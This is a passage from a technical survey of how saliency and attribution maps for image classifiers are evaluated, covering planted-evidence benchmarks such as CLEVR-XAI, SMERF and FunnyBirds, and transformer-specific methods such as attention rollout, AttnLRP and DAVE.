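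For a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, the overlap between the regions chosen before and after flipping rose from 0.14 to 0.27. The insertion score improved from 0.450 to 0.684 and the deletion score from 0.136 to 0.052, while accuracy fell from 93.60% to 93.32%. These gains are partly expected, because the training rewards regions that restore the prediction when added and weaken it when removed.

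The localization results depended on how the researchers computed the maps. On the full ImageNet collection, they compared maps from their region search with maps from Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method that played no part in this training:

| Map and score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Region search, pointing game | 82.4% | 89.1% |
| Region search, energy on the object | 55.1% | 68.3% |
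| Grad-ECLIP, pointing game | 86.6% | 86.4% |
| Grad-ECLIP, energy on the object | 74.0% | 75.0% |

With Grad-ECLIP, almost all the improvement disappears. The network may have become easier to explain by region search without relying much more on the object. Its ImageNet accuracy was 82.58%, compared with 82.15% for ordinary fine-tuning, so any change in the evidence it used had little effect on accuracy.

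## Tests where the evidence is planted, 2019–2026

Researchers have no correct map to compare a saliency map with, but they can plant the evidence themselves. They build images in which they know which pixels determine the label, or networks in which they know which pixels can affect the output, and check whether a saliency map marks those pixels. A network trained on such images may still ignore some of the planted evidence, as one in *AttributionLab* did, so a good benchmark also tests what the network learned.

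### Objects pasted onto scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images for each pairing of ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene, or 100,000 images in total. They trained one network to classify the images by object and another to classify them by scene.

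When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is about chance, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. Replacing the scene with grey had the opposite effect. These checks don't reveal how much credit each pixel deserves, but they do show that the objects matter far more to the object network. Yang and Kim built three tests on such comparisons:

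| What they compared | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Maps of the object network and the scene network for the same image | The object gets more credit in the object network |
| Maps of the scene network with and without the object | The object gets less credit than the scene pixels it covers |
| Maps with and without a dog that they had adjusted until it barely changed the output | The area gets about the same credit in both |

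Grad-CAM's maps differed most between the two networks, while guided backpropagation's changed little. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient also did best on the other two tests. In over 80% of images, most of the other methods marked the dog as much more important than the pixels it replaced, even though the dog barely affected the network's output.

The dog test may be too strict, because Yang and Kim counted only positive values. If some of the dog's pixels add 5 to the score and others subtract 5, the score stays the same, but a correct contribution map still marks the dog.

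They also varied how informative the dog was. Removing it lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when it appeared in every bamboo forest and in no other scene, but the drop was only 2 percentage points when it appeared in all ten kinds of scene. The importance assigned to the dog in Grad-CAM maps closely followed this decline in its effect on accuracy, and the other maps changed much less.

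### Questions about rendered shapes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses computer-rendered pictures of 3 to 10 spheres, cubes and cylinders on a grey floor. A network receives a picture and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The relevant object depends on the question, so the same picture can have different correct maps for different questions.

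There are 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones, which involve comparing, counting or locating objects. For the complex questions, there are several reasonable ways to define which objects are relevant. The strictest mask contains only objects that the question has to identify uniquely, such as the grey cube in "How many objects are left from the grey cube?". The table gives the average relevance mass accuracy, which is the share of a map's total relevance that fell on the relevant objects, for questions the network answered correctly. The complex column leaves out counting questions.

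| Method | Simple | Simple, large target | Complex, strictest mask | On any object, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

These are best-case scores. The researchers, who included LRP's co-inventor Samek, tried several settings for most methods and ten ways of combining the colour channels, and kept whatever scored highest on the simple questions. Integrated gradients scored 0.27 with the usual black baseline and 0.71 with a baseline in the average colour of the images. That average is close to the grey of the floor, so the floor gets almost no credit whatever the network has learned. The 0.97 in the last column is therefore partly due to the choice of baseline.

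The benchmark also assumes that the network uses the object each question is about. This assumption is safest for questions about colour, because the answer is visible only on that object. LRP scored 0.87 on those, about the same as on all simple questions, which supports the assumption. But a map can mark the right object perfectly and still not show why the network answered "metal" instead of "rubber" for the cyan sphere.

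### Four photographs in a grid

In the grid pointing game, researchers plant evidence at a known position by joining four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid. They use only photographs that the network classifies with high confidence. They then compute the map for one of the classes and measure the fraction of its positive value that falls in that class's cell. A map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25.

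However, the network still processes the whole grid. If two cells show different breeds of dog, fur in one cell can raise the score for the breed in the other, so a map that marks both cells may be correct. Rao, Böhle and Schiele rule out this influence between cells with a variant called DiFull in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), which extends their *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022). They pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give each cell its own classification layers. Pixels in the other cells then cannot affect the score, so any credit assigned to them is an error. They put the same class in two of the cells to make the test harder.

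Gradient methods are bound to pass almost perfectly, because the derivative for a disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM fails by marking both photographs of the repeated class. It averages the gradient over all cells and applies that average to every cell. Suppose a feature map has the value 4 in two cells, and the score depends only on the first, with a gradient of 1. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both cells 2. Multiplying each value by its own gradient gives 4 and 0, which is correct.

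This failure matters for networks that treat positions differently, such as game-playing agents with fully connected layers. It matters less for ordinary photographs, because many classifiers end in global average pooling, which treats all positions alike. In those classifiers, both copies raise the score, so Grad-CAM correctly marks both.

On the ordinary grid, where the network sees all four cells, most gradient methods scored close to chance when applied at the input pixels. When applied at the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from explaining only the last few layers.

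Blurring the pixel maps helped too. With a very wide blur, integrated gradients on VGG19 beat Grad-CAM. Blurring can help because it lets nearby positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose the target cell has the contributions 5, −4, 3 and −2, and another cell has 4, −5, 2 and −3. The target then has 8 of the 14 units of positive value, or 57%. If each cell is summed first, the totals are 2 and −2, and the target has all of the positive value. Blurring did not help gradient times input on networks with batch normalisation, a step that recentres the values between layers. Rao and colleagues suggest that recentring scrambles the signs of the contributions.

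LRP scored highest overall, but only with rules that strongly favour positive contributions. With LRP-γ, values of γ up to 0.01 gave poor localization at the pixels. Rao and colleagues explain that favouring positive contributions carries the sign pattern of the last layer down to the image, so the good score mostly reflects that layer. They also show that one can rewrite a network so that LRP assigns relevance to pixels with no influence, without changing the network's output for any image.

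A saliency method can get a perfect score on DiFull by spreading credit evenly over the right cell, so the score does not measure how well the method identifies the pixels that matter inside that cell.

### When several objects decide the answer

In the tests so far, the evidence was mostly a single object. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, varied how many objects determine the label. Their benchmark, SMERF, consists of small black images with up to three white objects in random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. These are some of the rules for the label:

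| Rule | Relevant objects |
|---|---|
| 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | Large box |
| 1 for the letter B, 0 for A | Letter |
| 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 | Both boxes |
| With the small box, 1 if the large box is also present, otherwise 0; without the small box, 1 for B and 0 for A | Depends on the image |

The researchers checked that each network was almost always right on new images of every permitted combination of objects, so it must follow the rule, at least on such images. They counted a map as successful if more than half of its total saliency fell on the relevant objects.

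When the rule depended on one object, most methods succeeded on average, except the gradient, SmoothGrad, the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. Adding an irrelevant object to the image still reduced the credit given to the relevant one. When the rule depended on several objects, every method did worse. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached the threshold on average, and Grad-CAM fell further. Integrated gradients marked practically every object under every rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule the network followed. Adversarial training improved the gradient's maps for the one-object rules, but the drop for rules with several objects remained.

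Part of this drop may come from the definition of a correct map. Under the last rule in the table, the answer for an image with a B and the small box is 0. Kim and colleagues count only the box as relevant, because the letter has no effect while the box is there. But suppose the network outputs 0.5 for an empty image, which never occurred in training. Adding the B first raises the output to 1, and adding the box then lowers it to 0. In the other order, the box lowers the output to 0 and the B changes nothing. Averaging the two orders, as Shapley values do, gives −0.75 to the box and +0.25 to the letter. The letter's credit is correct for a method that measures contributions from an empty image, but SMERF counts it as misplaced.

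This can't explain the poor results for the rule that requires both boxes, where the letter's Shapley value would be zero. Under that rule, only one method, a version of LRP, succeeded for every combination of objects.

The drop on CLEVR-XAI was much smaller. LRP fell from 0.85 on simple questions to 0.82 on complex ones, and guided backpropagation improved. However, the masks for complex questions can contain several objects, so highlighted pixels are more likely to fall inside them. CLEVR-XAI also has few questions in which one object determines whether another one matters.

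A deeper problem is that one number per pixel can't describe how pixels work together. For example, an AND gate and an OR gate both output 1 when their two inputs are 1. If either input drops to its baseline of 0, only the OR gate still outputs 1.

| Gate | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ | Interaction: f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| OR | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

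The maps for the AND gate and the OR gate are identical, although the AND gate needs both inputs and the OR gate needs only one. Telling the gates apart requires a score for the pair of inputs.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, study this problem with ANDOR, a collection of datasets built from such gates. They distinguish the smallest set of inputs that determines the answer from the set of all inputs that carry relevant information. For an OR gate with two 1s, either 1 alone determines the answer, so a method that marks only one of them isn't necessarily wrong. They also add irrelevant inputs, which should never rank above an input that the answer requires.

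In their earlier work with ANDOR, every method they analysed sometimes missed some of the necessary information. Many methods also gave irrelevant inputs scores that were above zero or varied strongly. A faint patch on a map may therefore mean nothing, but there is no fixed level below which one can ignore it. Schwenke and Atzmueller recommend scoring pairs of inputs, which they found better at distinguishing logical relations. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has more than a billion such pairs.

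### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, rendered 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They can remove any part and render the bird again without leaving a hole. In half of the training images, they removed a random number of parts so that the networks were used to incomplete birds. This avoids the main weakness of ordinary removal tests, which show a network images unlike those it was trained on.

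To test correctness, they add up the credit that a map gives each of the five parts, then compare the ranking of the parts with how much the class score drops when they remove each part on its own. They rescale the rank correlation so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Completeness measures whether a map picks out enough parts to identify the species without including parts that don't matter. Contrastivity measures whether maps for two other species highlight the parts that the bird shares with each of them. The table shows 7 of the 24 combinations of network and method.

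| Network and method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50, gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| B-cos network, its own map | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| BagNet, its own map | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

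Correctness was the weak point throughout. The highest correctness score was 0.79, equivalent to a rank correlation of 0.58, and integrated gradients on ResNet-50 had a correlation of only 0.18. Maps often showed which parts mattered, but not which mattered most. The completeness scores make the maps look somewhat better than they are, because Hesse and colleagues chose the threshold for counting a part as important to get the best balance on this benchmark.

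BagNet had the best average over the three measures. It classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, so parts of the image hardly interact. Hesse and colleagues suggest that BagNet may have scored well because a map with one value per pixel suits such a network. This explanation fits the results from SMERF and ANDOR, where maps became less reliable as interactions became more important. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time also ignores interactions. A low correctness score could therefore mean either that the map is wrong or that no single ranking of the parts describes the network.

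### From built images to photographs

Two of the benchmarks include tests with more realistic images, and their results differ. Kim and colleagues replaced SMERF's black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Every method then scored far below the threshold for the least favourable combination of objects, even when a single object decided the answer. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts for their birds, and the measurements hardly changed. They think the networks had learned to ignore the additions.

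The rankings also differ between benchmarks with planted evidence. Grad-CAM's maps were the best at distinguishing Yang and Kim's two networks but came last on CLEVR-XAI. Object size probably explains much of this. The pasted objects measured a third to a half of the scene, while many of CLEVR-XAI's rendered shapes were too small for Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Guided backpropagation did better than the gradient on CLEVR-XAI but worse with pasted objects. A ranking from any one of these benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for photographs.

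Failures on these tests are more informative than rankings. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, though passing doesn't guarantee success on harder tests. This inference is reasonable when the failure has a known cause that is also present in photographs, such as a grid too coarse for small objects. The cause matters because some errors depend on the network. Grad-CAM's error with repeated classes, for example, disappears in networks that treat all positions alike.

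### Pixels that cancel noise

Even when the evidence is planted on an object, a good network may also use pixels outside it. The shaded wall in the example based on Haufe and colleagues was a suppressor variable, an input that has no relation to the label but helps by cancelling noise in another input. Suppose the first pixel shows an object that is dark (0) or bright (10), plus glare of 0 or 20, and the second pixel shows only the glare. The label is 1 for a bright object.

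| First pixel | Second pixel | Label | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 1 | 10 |

The second pixel is 20 in half the images of each class, so it does not predict the class on its own. A threshold on the first pixel alone gets at most three of the four images right. Subtracting the second pixel from the first gets all four right, so a good network gives the second pixel a weight of −1.

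For the last image, gradient times input gives 30 to the first pixel and −20 to the second. Removing the second pixel raises the output from 10 to 30, so the network does use it. A benchmark with a mask around the object would still count the −20 as an error. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues analysed a similar problem with two inputs and correlated noise. Most of the popular methods they studied give the suppressor some importance.

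As with the shaded wall, the map correctly shows what the network uses but can mislead a user about what predicts the label. SMERF's background is plain black, so the network has nothing there to cancel. CLEVR-XAI varies the lighting, so its network could in principle use the floor to correct an object's apparent colour. A map that highlighted the floor would then be accurate.

### What the impossibility theorem says

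The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns a different use of maps, predicting what happens when a pixel changes. It covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, each pixel gets the credit that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

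One pixel is enough to show the idea. Its value is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. Three networks behave as follows:

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Credit | Effect of raising the pixel to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the output equals the pixel value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Rises to 0.6 |
| B: the output rises to 0.6 at 0.4, then falls | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Falls to 0.4 |
| C: like A from 0.4 to 0.6, but 0.5 at black | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Rises to 0.6 |

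A gets the same credit as B, which reacts in the opposite way, and different credit from C, which reacts in the same way. In each case, the behaviour far from the image determines the credit, and the behaviour near it determines the reaction.

The theorem generalises this to any two ways the output might respond to a pixel within some range around its present value, and to any rule that uses the map to decide between them. In the worst case over all networks with those responses, the rule detects the second response no more often than it raises a false alarm, so it does no better than guessing. The theorem requires the baseline to lie outside the range, which excludes black pixels measured against a black baseline. It also requires the set of possible networks to be rich enough to combine the chosen response with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size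 meet this condition.

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. The theorem is also compatible with complete methods predicting the effect of replacing a pixel with its baseline value. In the one-pixel example, the credit equals that effect. Integrated gradients can therefore do well on some removal tests without contradicting the theorem.

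Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst case is rare among trained networks. In three collections of small images, they changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. They used the maps to predict whether raising a pixel would raise the output, and whether the pixel had an unusually large effect. The predictions from integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in accuracy, as were those from the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. On simpler tabular data, the last three methods sometimes did much better than guessing.

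Running the network repeatedly avoids the problem if the user already suspects a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark of ten pixels and a network whose output can't change too abruptly. If changing those pixels by 5% can shift the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs on altered copies of the image are enough to detect this with over 90% probability and no false alarms.

### Cues that nobody suspected

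People look at saliency maps partly to find cues that nobody suspects, and this is one of the main reasons to use them. In most tests with planted cues, the researchers know where the cue is and check whether the map marks it. But a user who doesn't know about the cue has to notice it in the map and recognise it as a problem.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation can reveal a misleading cue to a user who doesn't know what it is. They planted cues in training images and confirmed that the networks relied on them. The explanations were ineffective at revealing unknown cues, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A map can mark where a source tag is, but blur is a property of a whole region, and highlighting that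 region doesn't show which of its properties the network used.

The saliency maps also highlighted misleading cues that the network did not rely on. A user who finds a suspicious patch in a map therefore has to alter the image and check whether the prediction changes.

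## Vision transformers and the rescoring of old results, 2020–2026

Most of the results so far come from convolutional networks. Since 2020, vision transformers have taken over much of image recognition, and their layers break assumptions behind Grad-CAM, LRP and gradient maps. Researchers adapted the old methods and invented new ones, and in 2026 two papers with mostly the same authors scored many of them side by side.

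### Patches, attention and the class token

A standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It adds one more, the class token, which starts out the same for every image. In each layer, every token collects information from the others through attention. The network computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each token, and token i receives

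oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is the softmax over j of qᵢ·kⱼ/√d

Here d is the length of the query. The weights Aᵢⱼ for one token add up to 1, so they look like shares of its attention. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. It adds the result to the token's previous values (a skip connection), and layer normalization keeps the numbers at a standard scale. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token.

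When a vision transformer classifies an image from its class token alone, the patch tokens leaving the last block don't affect the score, so their gradients are zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank. Grad-CAM has to use an earlier layer, and its results depend on which one.

Attention is a problem for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) because it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the image. For example, a weight of 0.5 times a value of 4 gives an output of 2. Each factor times its own derivative is also 2, so the two contributions add up to 4, twice the output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, prove that conservation, the rule that contributions must add up to the output, generally fails for such products. Skip connections preserve the total, but the individual contributions can be huge because the two numbers being added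 can nearly cancel.

According to *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), the patches and the attention between them produce grid-like patterns in pixel-level gradient maps, and these patterns look much the same for every image.

### Following attention back to the image

The attention weights are an obvious source for a map, but by the later layers each token already contains a mixture of many patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, therefore proposed attention rollout, which follows the mixing back through all the layers:

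Â = 0.5A + 0.5I, and rollout = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

Attention rollout averages each layer's attention weights over the heads, averages the resulting matrix with the identity matrix to account for the skip connection, and multiplies the matrices across layers. Suppose an image has two patches and the network has two layers. In the first layer, the class token attends equally to both patches, and both patches attend only to patch 2. In the second layer, the class token attends only to patch 1. The last layer's attention gives patch 1 all the credit. Rollout gives each patch 0.375 and leaves 0.25 on the class token, because half of what patch 1 held after the first layer came from patch 2.

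Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout only on text. In a small network that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, the rank correlation with the effect of blanking out each word was 0.29 for the final layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. In a network for judging sentiment, raw attention and rollout correlated only weakly with the gradients (0.09 and 0.13). They warned that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions.

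Attention rollout gives the same map for every class, and it can't distinguish attention that raises a class score from attention that lowers it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still values it as a direct reading of how the network routes information. Rollout may show that routing, but it doesn't show how the classifier uses the information.

Chefer and colleagues kept the multiplication across layers and replaced the attention weights with

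Ā = I + the average over heads of (∇A × R)⁺

∇A is the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight, and R is the weight's relevance. They rescale relevance at products and skip connections to keep its total constant. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, which removes attention that counts against the class. They tested ViT-B/16 on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with object masks and, separately, measured its average accuracy as they removed 10% to 90% of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked.

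| Method | Overlap with masks (IoU) | Accuracy during removal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 62.0% | 17.0% |
| LRP through the last attention layer only | 57.9% | 19.6% |
| Rollout | 55.4% | 20.1% |
| Last layer's attention | 46.4% | 24.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.8% | 34.1% |
| LRP through all layers | 32.9% | 41.9% |

Unlike in most comparisons, localization and removal rank the methods in the same order here. But rollout, which ignores the class, came within seven points of the best overlap, so a good score here is weak evidence that a map shows why the network chose one class over another. Chefer and colleagues said they aimed to "improve the performance on the acceptable benchmarks of the field". They did not address whether a map should cover the whole object or only the decisive parts.

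### Relevance through products, softmax and normalization

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalization as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues gave LRP a separate rule for each problematic step.

Each factor in a product gets half the product's relevance. In the example of 0.5 × 4, a relevance of 2 is split into 1 for the attention weight (0.5) and 1 for the value (4).

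For the softmax, they approximate the function by a straight line at the current input. If zⱼ is a number entering the softmax, Aⱼ the resulting weight and Rⱼ that weight's relevance, then zⱼ receives

zⱼ × (Rⱼ − Aⱼ Σₖ Rₖ)

Inputs of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input gets 1 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.27 and the second gets 0. The other 0.73 goes to the constant term of the straight line and is lost.

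Normalization is worse, because doubling all its inputs leaves its output unchanged. A simple stand-in is f = x₁/(x₁ + x₂), which is 0.67 at the input (2, 1). The gradient there is (0.11, −0.22), so gradient times input gives (0.22, −0.22), which adds up to zero. The sum is zero for every function whose output stays the same when all its inputs are scaled together. AttnLRP treats the denominator as a constant, here 3. The gradient is then (0.33, 0), and multiplying it by the input attributes the whole 0.67 to x₁.

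Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than earlier methods on several language models and on vision transformers. Their rules cover standard attention. Newer networks merge neighbouring patches, restrict attention to windows or replace the softmax, and each change seemed to need new rules.

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, argue that all these designs combine four types of operation:

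| Type | Examples | What happens to the relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Weighted sums, convolutions, pooling | Divided by a rule like LRP-γ |
| Product of two signals | Attention weights times values | Passed to one factor, with the other held constant |
| Normalization or gate | Softmax, layer normalization | Passed to the numerator, with the denominator held constant |
| Rearrangement | Splitting into heads or windows | Copied to the original position |

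If each step preserves the total, so does any chain of steps. Merging four neighbouring patches, for example, means placing their tokens end to end (a rearrangement) and then applying a linear map. To cover a new network, a programmer only has to label its parts. The paper says that no earlier method had offered a unified treatment, but *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) had already proposed a version of LRP for any model. That version works through the graph of basic operations that the software records.

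HiLRP drops AttnLRP's softmax rule and sends all the relevance through the values. In the researchers' comparison, this preserved 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 with the softmax rule. On ViT-B, however, the softmax rule localized objects better, even though its map was a worse account of how the class score adds up.

Conservation is also less complete in practice than in the proofs. The total attribution that reached the pixels was between 0.13 and 0.77 of the class score, depending on the network. The theory doesn't determine the value of γ, which affects localization on every network.

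### Holding the attention weights constant

DAVE starts from the gradient instead of relevance. It writes a layer as F(X) = L(X)X + B, where L(X) is a table of weights that itself depends on the input X, and B is a constant. By the product rule, the layer's derivative has two parts:

derivative of F = L(X) + (derivative of L)X

The second part describes how the weights would change if the input changed slightly. Wróbel and colleagues discard it as unstable. In the simplest case, the weight is L(x) = x and the output is L(x)x = x². At x = 3, the derivative is 6, of which 3 is the weight and 3 comes from the weight changing with the input. Multiplying the whole derivative by the input gives 18, twice the output, while multiplying only the weight by the input gives the correct 9.

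One method removes the grid pattern by rotating the image by up to 20 degrees in either direction, adding a little noise, computing the weights and rotating the result back. It averages 50 such results and multiplies the average by the image. The grid stays fixed to the frame while the object turns, so rotating the results back aligns the object's pattern and misaligns the grid.

They scored the maps with the grid pointing game, in which the evidence comes from one of four joined photographs, and by the share of each map that fell inside object boxes in ordinary ImageNet photographs. DeiT III is a vision transformer with an improved training recipe.

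| Method | Grid, ViT-B | Grid, DeiT III | Boxes, ViT-B | Boxes, DeiT III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7% | 30.0% | 55.3% | 67.3% |
| AttnLRP | 58.4% | 53.8% | 60.8% | 77.7% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 55.0% | 52.3% | 80.8% | 81.9% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 65.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% |

DAVE scored best in three of these four comparisons. The box scores can be compared with a baseline from Kohlbrenner and colleagues, who found that relevance spread evenly over ImageNet photographs puts 54.7% of its total inside the boxes. If that baseline applies here, gradient times input on ViT-B was no better than chance, and AttnLRP was only slightly better, although it nearly matched DAVE on the grid. DAVE also scored best in a test that removes the lowest-ranked pixels, during which the class probability should stay high.

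A B-cos transformer has a built-in explanation, whose contributions add up to the class score. On one such model, DAVE raised the grid score from 79.7% to 84.0% and the box score from 69.4% to 78.6%. But DAVE averages over rotated and noisy copies of the image, and the result is not guaranteed to add up to the class score. The closer match with objects therefore again came with a weaker link to the model's calculation.

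HiLRP and DAVE both hold the attention weights constant, so their maps show what the network took from the patches it attended to, but not why it attended to them. Suppose a collar makes a network attend to a dog's face, and the network then identifies the breed from the face. Removing the collar would change the answer, but if the collar acted only through the attention weights, both methods would highlight the face and attribute nothing to the collar.

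### Thirteen methods on eight networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and seven transformers. It used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object masks, and explained whichever class the network predicted. Rollout ran only on ViT-B/16 because the other transformers have no class token, and AttnLRP ran only on that model because it had no rules for the others' kinds of attention.

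For the pointing game, they drew a box around each mask. The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61. They also measured the share of each map's total value that falls inside the exact mask, which is 0.18 for a random map. They ran this second test on only four gradient methods and two CAM methods, and the table shows one of each.

| Network | Grad-CAM, box | Grad-CAM, mask | VarGrad, box | VarGrad, mask |
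|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin (attention within windows) | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 (shortened keys and values) | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT (windows and a wide grid) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT (partly convolutional) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 (no softmax) | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
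| EfficientViT-B2 (no softmax) | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Many methods score near the maximum on the box score, which measures how often a map's highest point falls inside a large rectangle that is mostly background. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92. On three transformers, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 while placing only 51% to 60% of its value on the object.

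No method exceeded 0.60 on the masks, but the mask score penalises a coarse grid as well as a wrong location, so even a well-placed map can score low. Many of these networks end in a grid of 7 by 7 cells. An object that fills 18% of the image could be a square 95 pixels wide. An evenly bright blob centred on that square but extending half a cell (16 pixels) beyond it on each side would score only 0.56.

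Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance came largely from scoring maps against boxes, because VarGrad ties or beats it on five of the eight networks when the maps are scored against exact masks. But VarGrad already did so on four of the eight under the box score, and Grad-CAM still leads by 0.12 to 0.16 on ViT-B/16, Swin and MaxViT under the mask score. Grad-CAM's maps looked nearly perfect under the box score, and the mask score mainly corrects that impression.

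### Do rankings carry over?

The researchers ranked the methods by box score on each network and correlated the rankings between networks. The average correlation was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17.

Saturation probably explains part of this, because when eight methods score between 0.92 and 0.98, a few photographs can change their order. The large drops are harder to explain this way. Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on ViT-B/16, below the score for a random point. In the mask test, VarGrad was among the top three of six methods on every network, counting one tie, so some of the ranking carries over between networks.

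A plausible reason for the failure of Grad-CAM++, proposed in the benchmark, is that the method divides one derivative by a sum of others, which can be close to zero. If the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 2 − 1.9 = 0.1, the result is 10. A slight change in the image can make the denominator 2 − 2.1 = −0.1 and the result −10. When every token attends to every other, the sum contains many terms of both signs, which makes such near-cancellations more likely.

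In a further test, the researchers changed 100 images slightly and measured how much the maps changed relative to their size. On ViT-B/16, the median change for Grad-CAM++ was 2.0, the mean was 18.1 and the worst case was 523. On Swin, where attention stays within windows, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM. Rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its maps were nearly flat, which makes stability easy to achieve.

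The result for Grad-CAM itself depends on the software. Its average change on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main comparison but 0.27 in the smaller rerun, which used different code. The choice of layer may also explain why Grad-CAM had the highest mask score here but did poorly on the same type of network in the tests by Chefer and colleagues, though the two studies used different scores.

### Two explanations for one failure

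Grad-CAM did worst on the two EfficientViT networks, which replace the softmax with a product that takes less computation. *HiLRP*, which appeared in September 2026, attributes the failure to the lack of a final spatial feature map, which Grad-CAM needs. But the benchmark, which appeared a month earlier, reports that the networks did have a final feature map, of 7 by 7 cells, the same size as in Swin. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and two colleagues worked on both. The map's values varied less from place to place than Swin's, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.29 against 0.56.

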